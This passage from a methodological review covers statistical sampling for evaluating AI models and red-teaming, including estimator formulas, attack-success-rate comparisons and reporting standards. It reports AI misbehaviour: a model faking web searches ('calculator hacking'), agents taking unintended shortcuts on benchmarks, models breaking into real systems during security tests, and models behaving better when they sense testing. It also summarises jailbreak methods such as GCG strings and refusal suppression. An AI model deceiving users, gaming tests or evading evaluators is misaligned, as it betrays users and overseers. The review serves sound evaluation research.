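*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) suggests that much of DeepEST's imprecision comes from its design. The paper compared eight ways of sampling 200 inputs for nine image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles. DeepEST found the most failures in seven of nine combinations of image collection and score, but it was one of the two least accurate methods for estimating performance.

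Plain importance sampling, which draws each input with probability proportional to its score, usually estimated performance about as well as random sampling. It also found more failures, though not always many more. With LSA as the score, it found 25 failures on the digits against 15 for random sampling, and 64 on CIFAR-10 against 57. The gain was larger for one of the steering networks, where it found 32 errors of at least 12.5 degrees against 10. For that network, its typical estimation error of 0.4% was also the lowest of the eight methods.

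Scores based on an autoencoder's reconstruction error helped less consistently. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress and rebuild images. It tends to rebuild unusual images badly, so its error can serve as an outlier score. For one steering network, importance sampling with these scores found hardly more of the network's large errors than random sampling.

The other inaccurate method first picks a group of inputs with similar scores, favouring groups with high scores, and then draws inputs at random from that group. Its estimates jumped whenever it drew a failure whose score had suggested a correct answer. In some cases its error was larger with 800 labels than with 50. Its median error often looked normal even when a few repetitions had very large errors, so reporting only median errors can hide this problem.

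### LURE and active testing of language models

DeepEST's final formula averages the $z_k$ equally, so a failure found early counts in almost every later term, while one found late counts in few. The levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, removes this dependence on order. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth introduced it in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021). It multiplies the loss on the $m$-th of $M$ inputs, drawn without replacement, by

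$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\cdot\frac{1-g_m}{g_m},$$

where $g_m$ is the input's chance of being picked in that draw, divided by the chance it would have had in a uniform draw from the $N-m+1$ inputs that remained. The estimate is the average of the weighted losses:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{LURE}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m\,y_{i_m}.$$

Suppose we draw 200 inputs from 10,000. If the first input drawn was four times as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling, its weight is 0.26. If it was a quarter as likely, its weight is 3.94. When all draws are uniform, every weight is 1. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that unusual examples that are more likely to be sampled contribute proportionally less to the total.

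Berrada and colleagues used LURE to test large language models, but they did not select by outlier score. They guided the draws with a surrogate, a second language model that estimates what the correct label might be. They gave it a small number of randomly chosen labelled examples in its prompt and did not train it further. The chance of drawing an input was proportional to the tested model's expected loss if the surrogate's label probabilities were right:

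$$a(x)=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y),$$

where $\pi$ gives the surrogate's probabilities, $f(x)$ is the tested model's output and $\ell$ is the loss. This value is high where the tested model is confident in an answer that the surrogate considers unlikely, and where both are uncertain. An input can be entirely ordinary and still score high.

Berrada and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters on four tasks: judging film reviews, telling subjective from objective sentences, judging financial news and recognising hate speech. LURE reduced the squared error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling, across tasks, tested models, surrogates and budgets of up to 400 labels. Random sampling would need roughly 47% more labels to match that error.

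Each error behind the 32% figure is a median over repeated runs, so the figure does not measure the risk of an occasional large error. The *DeepSample* results show that a median can look good even when a few runs go badly wrong.

A surrogate a tenth the size of the tested model was enough, even when the draws depended only on the surrogate's uncertainty and the tested model had not first been run on the whole pool. On harder exam questions from many subjects, the method beat random sampling in most cases and did only slightly worse in the hardest one. The one clear failure on the original tasks came from mislabeled film reviews, as described earlier.

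An evaluator who runs the test once needs to estimate its error. Berrada and colleagues estimated LURE's mean squared error by resampling the weighted losses from a single run, and their nominal 95% intervals for that error contained the true value 88% of the time. As in the medical studies, resampling cannot reproduce a failure that is missing from the original sample.

### Stratified sampling and Neyman allocation

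Stratified sampling avoids giving every input its own weight. The evaluator divides the pool into groups called strata, for example by ranges of the outlier score, and draws a simple random sample from each. If stratum $h$ has $N_h$ inputs, of which the evaluator labels $m_h$ and finds a failure rate of $\hat\theta_h$, the estimate and its approximate variance are

$$\hat\theta=\sum_h\frac{N_h}{N}\hat\theta_h,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\sum_h\Big(\frac{N_h}{N}\Big)^2\frac{\sigma_h^2}{m_h},$$

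where $\sigma_h=\sqrt{\theta_h(1-\theta_h)}$ is the standard deviation of outcomes in the stratum. For a fixed total number of labels, the variance is lowest when

$$m_h\propto N_h\sigma_h.$$

Neyman allocation puts more labels into large strata and into strata where outcomes vary. A stratum where every input fails, or none does, needs hardly any labels.

In the running example, $N_h\sigma_h$ is 500 × 0.4 = 200 for the outliers and 9,500 × 0.14 = 1,330 for the other prompts, so the outliers should receive about 13% of the labels. The table compares this allocation with the two earlier ways of using 1,000 labels.

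| Design | Outliers labelled | Failures found | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 50 | 29 | 0.50 points |
| Neyman allocation | 131 | 44 | 0.46 points |
| All outliers and 500 others | 500 | 110 | 0.58 points |

Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate, but only by a small margin, and it finds fewer than half as many failures as the last design.

To use Neyman allocation, the evaluator needs to know how much outcomes vary in each stratum before labelling anything. Liu and colleagues estimated this for language models with a smaller surrogate model, which answered each question ten times. They grouped answers with the same meaning and calculated the semantic entropy, which is zero if all ten answers agree and rises as they spread over more alternatives:

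$$\text{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}p_c\log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of meaning $c$. Questions with zero entropy formed one stratum, and the others formed four strata of equal size. Within each stratum, Liu and colleagues took the average share of the ten answers that agreed with the most common one, $p_h$, and set

$$m_h\propto N_h\big(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}+0.75\big).$$

The square root cannot exceed 0.5, so with the constant of 0.75, no stratum can receive more than about 1.7 times as many labels per question as another. A surrogate that is wrong about which questions are difficult can therefore do only limited harm. The estimate remains unbiased however poor the surrogate is, as long as every stratum gets at least one label.

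With 70 labels, this reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling. On four benchmarks, it needed 15% to 28% fewer labels for the same precision. In one case, where GPT-5.4 Nano guided the testing of GPT-5.4, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 randomly sampled ones. The savings are small, and knowing the exact variation in each stratum would have added little. In one set of tests, the squared error averaged 83.7% of the error from random sampling with the surrogate's estimates of that variation, and 82.8% with the true values.

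Liu and colleagues also tried two versions of LURE on the same benchmarks, and neither beat random sampling. They blame the weights LURE gives individual questions. If the surrogate is confident about a question the tested model gets wrong, LURE rarely draws that question and gives it a very large weight when it does. Berrada and colleagues had better results with LURE, but their models picked one of a few labels, while Liu and colleagues' models wrote free text. Both studies sampled by a surrogate's uncertainty, so neither shows how well an outlier score would work for language models.

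### Very rare failures

The largest reported savings come when failures are both rare and concentrated. Estimating a failure rate of 0.001% to within a tenth of its value takes about ten million uniform draws. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, studied such failures by varying the names and numbers in templates for school mathematics problems, creating about 100,000 versions of each.

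The failures were concentrated on particular input values. In one template about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In another, 86% of a Qwen model's failures occurred when the water term in the sugar-to-water ratio was 1, which tended to lead the model to convert units.

To exploit this, Kim, Gu and colleagues used the cross-entropy method. It starts with uniform draws, checks the model's answers, and makes the names and numbers that occur in failures more likely in the next round. After ten rounds, they mixed the resulting distribution with 10% to 50% uniform draws and estimated the failure rate by importance sampling. The method relies on known failures, which were easy to identify here because each template determines the correct answer. This is not true of most red-team prompts.

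In one exceptional case, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single template, the method needed 156 times fewer draws than uniform sampling to reach an equally narrow confidence interval. With 10% of draws made uniformly, the median saving across all 52 reported combinations of model, template and voting rule was about 2.8-fold, and only six savings were above tenfold. These figures use the best number of draws per round for each precision, which Kim, Gu and colleagues identified after testing several, whereas an evaluator would have to choose it in advance.

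The 156-fold saving applied when the model answered each problem 16 times and the most common answer counted. With four answers per problem, the saving on the same template was 1.06-fold. Voting removes occasional slips, so the model tends to get a given problem either always right or always wrong, and the remaining failures fall on fewer problems. Kim, Gu and colleagues describe drawing problems in proportion to their chance of failing as the ideal design. It is ideal if each problem always gives the same result. If every problem fails some of the time, this design is no better than uniform sampling (third row of the table for the running example), and the square-root rule is best.

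The method can still reveal differences that ordinary benchmarks would miss. On one template, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but the Qwen model's failure rate of 0.061% was 2.4 times that of gpt-oss-20b.

### When the sample misses a kind of failure

A sampling method can meet the coverage condition and still miss an important kind of failure in a sample of practical size. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) provide the clearest measurements of this problem in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They wanted to know how often a language model still writes insecure code after training that makes such code rare. They sampled different outputs for the same prompt, so the study does not test outlier scores, but it uses the same kind of weighting.

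Reichherzer and colleagues first made failures common. Training had changed the probability of each next word piece, and they reversed that change, going beyond the original model if necessary. They then drew 1,024 outputs from this altered model and weighted each failure by

$$w(y)=\frac{p_{\text{target}}(y)}{p_{\text{altered}}(y)},$$

the ratio of the output's probability under the model of interest to its probability under the altered one. They compared the result with a direct count from many more outputs of the model of interest. They also calculated what share of the failures in that count were programs that the altered model had produced in its sample as well.

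For seven of the 12 targets that involved writing a whole function, this share was at least 90%, and the weighted estimates were between 0.80 and 1.37 times the direct count. The estimates were much worse where the share was close to zero. One was 1.3% of the direct count, another was 4.1%, and a third was 11 times too high because a rare failure with a very large weight happened to appear. A second version of the method, which used labelled trial runs to choose how far to alter the model, gave similarly low estimates for the first two, at 1.6% and 5.5% of the direct count.

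The estimates were unbiased because the altered model could have written any of the failing programs, but 1,024 outputs did not include the ones that made up most of the target's failures. The confidence intervals did not show the problem. The estimate that was 1.3% of the direct count had a 95% interval of 0.8% to 2% of that count.

ALE's main estimate avoids reweighting. It measures how quickly the failure rate changes as the model is altered, and extends that trend back to the model of interest. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count. Where the altered model had missed most kinds of failure, the trend was more accurate than reweighting, but it could be badly wrong, with one estimate at 12% of the direct count and another five times too high. The method needs the word probabilities of two versions of the model and has no direct equivalent for a pool of prompts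 ranked by outlier score.

Draws guided by outlier scores will mostly miss failures on ordinary-looking inputs. Mixing in uniform draws limits the weights of these failures, but a small sample may still contain none of them. If an evaluator makes 1,000 draws, 200 of them uniform, a kind of failure that affects 0.1% of the pool and always gets a very low score has only about an 18% chance of appearing. By the rule of three, a 95% chance would take about 3,000 uniform draws, as many as a separate reference sample would need.

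## What selected red-team prompts can and cannot show

Every correction described so far starts from a pool of inputs that exists before the evaluator selects any. Red-teamers often have no such pool. They write prompts to make a model fail, drop the ones that don't work and improve the ones that nearly do. How well the resulting prompts support a claim depends on whether the claim is that a failure is possible, that it occurs at a certain rate in a stated pool, or that one model is safer than another.

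### Showing that a failure is possible

A single failure shows that a model can fail, if the team can reproduce it and a person has confirmed that the response is harmful. The prompt can come from the top of an outlier ranking or from a week of trial and error, and the team needs no reference sample. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempts it from its criticism of attack success rates.

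A reproduced failure is strong evidence that a model can produce a harmful output, however many of its other responses are harmless. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a model that can produce a certain harmful output with one that cannot. If the testing procedure would produce a false finding 1% of the time, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model can produce the output by about 100. When failures are rare, a test without any barely changes those odds, because a model that can produce the output would usually pass too.

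A reproduced failure does not show how common the problem is, because a model that answers a dangerous request once in a thousand attempts can produce the same failure as one that answers it every time.

### Estimating how often attacks succeed

Before reporting an attack success rate, a team has to define what the rate measures. Chouldechova and colleagues propose a "probabilistic threat model" with three parts: an exact criterion for success, a distribution over the harmful requests that attackers might make, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources. The attack success rate then estimates the chance that an attack succeeds on a request drawn from that distribution.

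Testers who write their own prompts also have to build a pool to sample from. They could combine 200 harmful requests with 50 ways of disguising them and draw prompts at random from the 10,000 combinations. The result would apply to those 10,000 prompts, and to real attacks only as far as the requests and disguises resemble what attackers use.

If a team labels only the prompts with the highest outlier scores, the attack success rate describes those prompts, not the whole pool. This selection raised the rate from 2.9% to 20% in the running example and halved it in the variant. The team can accurately report that 20% of its 500 most unusual prompts succeeded, but it needs the weighted reference sample to estimate the rate for the pool.

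Random sampling does not help if the pool contains the wrong prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a study of jailbreaks, which are attacks that get around a model's safety training. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities, might violate it for seven and would not for two. Without any jailbreak, 31% to 52% of the 160 requests counted as successful attacks, depending on the model.

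Kaur compared the prompts in two widely used red-team benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This shows the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use, but they might still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks to compare them with.

### Comparing two models

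Suppose model A fails on 2.9% of a pool of prompts. Its developer labels the 500 prompts with the highest perplexity and finds that A fails on 20% of them. Model B fails on 5% of the same pool, but its developer selects prompts by distance between embeddings. This method mostly picks prompts that B refuses, so B fails on only 1% of the selected prompts. Based on the published rates, B looks twenty times as safe as A, although it fails 1.7 times as often across the whole pool.

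To compare the models, the developers need to estimate each one's failure rate on the whole pool or run both on the same random prompts. Running both on one selected subset would compare them only on that subset, and even that comparison could be unfair if the outlier score came from one model's activations.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for comparing attack success rates: the rates must estimate comparable quantities (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). A comparison of A and B fails the first condition if each developer presents its rate as describing only its own subset, and the second if each presents its rate as the rate for the whole pool.

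Published comparisons also violate the first condition by counting attempts differently. One study reported that a method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older attack called GCG. The researchers generated one response per request for GCG, but for their own method they generated 392 under 49 settings and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful. If each response independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. Keeping the highest-scoring response also selects by score, but among outputs instead of prompts.

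Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone achieves. They sent the 160 requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any jailbreak, at a setting that makes responses highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had succeeded on 88% with about 50 attempts, though with a different judge.

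Judges can make a comparison invalid even if both models receive the same prompts and the same number of attempts. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful responses half the time, and the judge correctly classifies about 80% of each model's responses, but the measured rates of harmful responses are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

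Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. They attacked Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 520 requests each, using GCG, which adds a computer-optimised string of characters to a request. Eight automated judges, taken from earlier red-teaming papers or matching methods used in them, graded the same 1,040 responses, and one of the researchers labelled them by hand.

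| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The models were about equally vulnerable according to the human labels, and six of the eight judges also scored them within one percentage point of each other. The other two judges, shown in the table, disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. After correction for multiple tests, the difference between the models remained statistically significant for OpenAI Moderation but not for the HarmBench classifier.

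The two judges made different kinds of errors. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 responses that human annotators labelled as successes, and 14 of those 16 answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotators did not label as successes. Of these, 32 appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. A selection rule that favours one of these topics would therefore change how often each judge errs.

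The choice of judge affected large differences much less. Every judge rated a second attack, which suppresses refusals by altering the model's internal activations, at least 58 points more successful than GCG. One person provided the human labels, which Wan and colleagues treat as a reference point rather than the truth, but the judges' disagreement does not depend on those labels.

### Selected and random prompts side by side

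OpenAI has published the most direct comparison of selected and random prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of predicting how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. One used Challenging Prompts, a selected set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. For the other, they drew conversations at random from recent traffic and had the new model write the next response. After release, they applied the same automated graders to real conversations with the new model.

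The table shows some of the changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The last two columns give unsafe responses per 100,000.

| Category | Unsafe on selected prompts | Forecast from random prompts | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 19.0% → 21.0% | 37.6 → 36.5 | 56.0 → 63.4 |
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 14.3 → 25.1 | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 26.2 → 15.9 | 24.9 → 15.9 |
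| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 19.7 → 12.0 | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 4.6 |

No single factor converts failure rates on the selected prompts into rates in real use. GPT-5.4's failure rate on the selected prompts was about 330 times its rate in real use for harassment, and about 150 times for hate. It had no failures on the selected prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but did fail on such requests in real use. For violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had a higher failure rate than GPT-5.2 on the selected prompts, but its rate in real use was more than a third lower than GPT-5.2's.

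Across three model releases, 13 category rates in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The random prompts predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the selected prompts predicted 7. Three of the six misses for the selected prompts were ties on extremism, where no model failed on any selected prompt, so those prompts could not show a change in either direction.

Even with random prompts, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate in real use was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the real product, which choosing prompts at random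 cannot correct.

These results are indirect evidence about outlier scores, because OpenAI selected the prompts by past failures. Such a set is also subject to the regression to the mean described earlier. In the GPT-5.6 system card, a safety report published with that model, OpenAI again reports results on Challenging Prompts next to a forecast from simulated deployment. It warns that error rates on Challenging Prompts do not represent average traffic.

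A high failure rate on selected prompts can also come from the grading rules. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports that 13.2% of the model's responses to selected prompts about hate counted as unsafe, up from 5.7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the GPT-5.5 score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

Evaluators outside a company can use a public pool, with some loss of accuracy. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for recent private traffic. They were right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

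### When a clean result is evidence of safety

If a team finds no failures, it will want to count this as evidence that the model is safe. Kaur shows that it is evidence only if the same procedure would find failures more often in an unsafe model than in an acceptable one. Let $q_1$ be the chance that one trial finds a failure in an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable model. After $n$ independent trials without a failure, the odds that the model is unsafe change by the factor

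$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^{n}.$$

Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9. A team that started with a 50% chance that the model is unsafe should now put it at 10%.

If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure reduces the odds that the model is unsafe only by a factor of 1.5, which still leaves a 40% chance. Even five independent campaigns without success would be weaker evidence than one campaign of the first kind. A high attack success rate against unsafe models therefore does not alone make a procedure informative. Prompts made of broken characters have the opposite problem, a success rate that is too low. If neither kind of model ever gives them a harmful answer, $q_1$ and $q_0$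 are both zero and a clean result does not change the odds.

The exponent $n$ counts independent trials, but red-team prompts are often not independent. Suppose an unsafe model fails on 2% of a pool and an acceptable one on 1%. If 500 independent random prompts produce no failures, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of about 160. If the prompts are instead ten paraphrases of each of 50 templates, as in the earlier example of clustering, $n$ is only 50 and the factor is 1.7. Paraphrases of an odd prompt tend to have similar perplexity, so a perplexity cut-off may select whole groups of them.

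Selecting by outlier score also makes the 500 prompts dependent on each other, even if none are paraphrases, because they all miss any kind of failure that always gets ordinary scores. The rule of three therefore does not apply to them, and finding no failures among them leaves the failure rate of the other 9,500 unknown.

The same counting error arises when an expert adapts each prompt to the model's previous answers. Kaur counts a hundred such prompts as one trial rather than a hundred, because the later prompts depend on the earlier ones. To get a second trial, another tester has to start from scratch without seeing the first tester's results.

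To estimate $q_1$, the team must run the same procedure on a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. Measuring $q_0$ is harder because the team needs a model that it already considers acceptable. If the model under test recognises that it is being tested and therefore behaves better, a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

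### What targeted selection finds

Selecting prompts can still help find failures. Broadwater and Broadwater also used their five-response run and features of each prompt's text to train a model that predicts which prompts will fail. They used the model to rank the prompts that had not yet failed, then checked the ranking against the 150-response run. For Qwen, the top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of the ranked prompts that failed at least once in that run, and for Gemma it contained 18.7%. A random tenth would contain 10% on average.

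A developer with a fixed budget for repeated testing could therefore find about two and a half times as many of Qwen's hidden failures by testing the top-ranked tenth of prompts instead of a random tenth. But 589 of the 790 prompts with hidden failures were outside the top tenth, so a low rank did not guarantee that a prompt was safe. The ranking also learns from observed failures, so an outlier score might not do as well.

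Evaluators of AI agents have a similar problem, because transcripts, the records of what an agent did during a task, can be too long and numerous to read in full. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends looking at both random transcripts and deliberately chosen ones. A successful run with suspiciously few steps, for instance, may show that the agent found an unintended shortcut. To validate an automated scanner that reports only suspected problems, the paper advises also reviewing transcripts the scanner did not flag, ideally with reviewers who cannot see its output.

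In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used one set of labels both to find problems and to measure a scanner's recall. Their scanners searched agent transcripts for flaws in the tests themselves. In one task, the agent was supposed to run a program and read a label from the resulting plot, but it copied the label from the program's code instead. Reviewers checked up to 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, and Mohl and colleagues weighted the results to account for this sampling.

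For flaws that gave an agent access to the answer, the scanner based on GPT-5.4 had an estimated recall of 70%, with a 95% interval from 58% to 84%. For broken tools, estimated recall was 74%, but the interval ran from 42% to 100%. Mohl and colleagues estimate that measuring recall well takes about 100 confirmed flaws. If one transcript in ten had a flaw, a purely random sample would need about 1,000 transcripts to include that many. Their reviewers could see the scanner's output, which may have made them agree with it more often than they would have if they had worked independently.

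*Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares the software that runs AI agents, also favours informative cases in its sampling. For each combination of model and software, its main sample contains 80 runs, 60 of which did not earn full marks. Each run's record includes its inclusion probability, so an analyst can still estimate how common each type of error is across all runs.

Weights cannot correct for transcripts that never enter the pool. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic reported searching about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and finding three. The search had missed a separate set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. A later scan of that set found a fourth incident, which no random sample of the 141,000 could have included.

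### What a report should disclose

Published reports often omit the definitions and counts that readers need to interpret a rate. Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harmfulness and only five developed their own definition. Kaur looked at nine published safety disclosures and found exact counts of both failures and trials for only one harm rate.

Exact counts can also be ambiguous. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to at least one harmful response. Anthropic had generated five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total. The failure rate per prompt is 1.2%, but the rate per response could be from 0.24% to 1.2%, depending on how many responses to those four prompts were harmful.

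A report on selected red-team prompts should therefore state:

- whether it claims that a failure is possible, estimates a rate or compares models
- where the pool came from, how many prompts it contains, what it leaves out and how many prompts share a template
- which outlier score the team used, with its representation, fitting data and cut-off, and which other scores the team tried
- the numbers of prompts and failures in the selected subset and in the reference sample, separately, with the inclusion probabilities
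- the model version and settings, the number of attempts per prompt, and whether one harmful response among several counts as a success
- the definition of harm, the judge's version, instructions and cut-off, and its error rates on human-labelled responses from each model and from both groups of prompts
- the estimated failure rate for the whole pool, with an interval that allows for related prompts, next to the rate for the selected subset
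- for a clean result, what counts as one independent trial, how often the same procedure finds failures in a model known to be unsafe, and how often it finds them in an acceptable one
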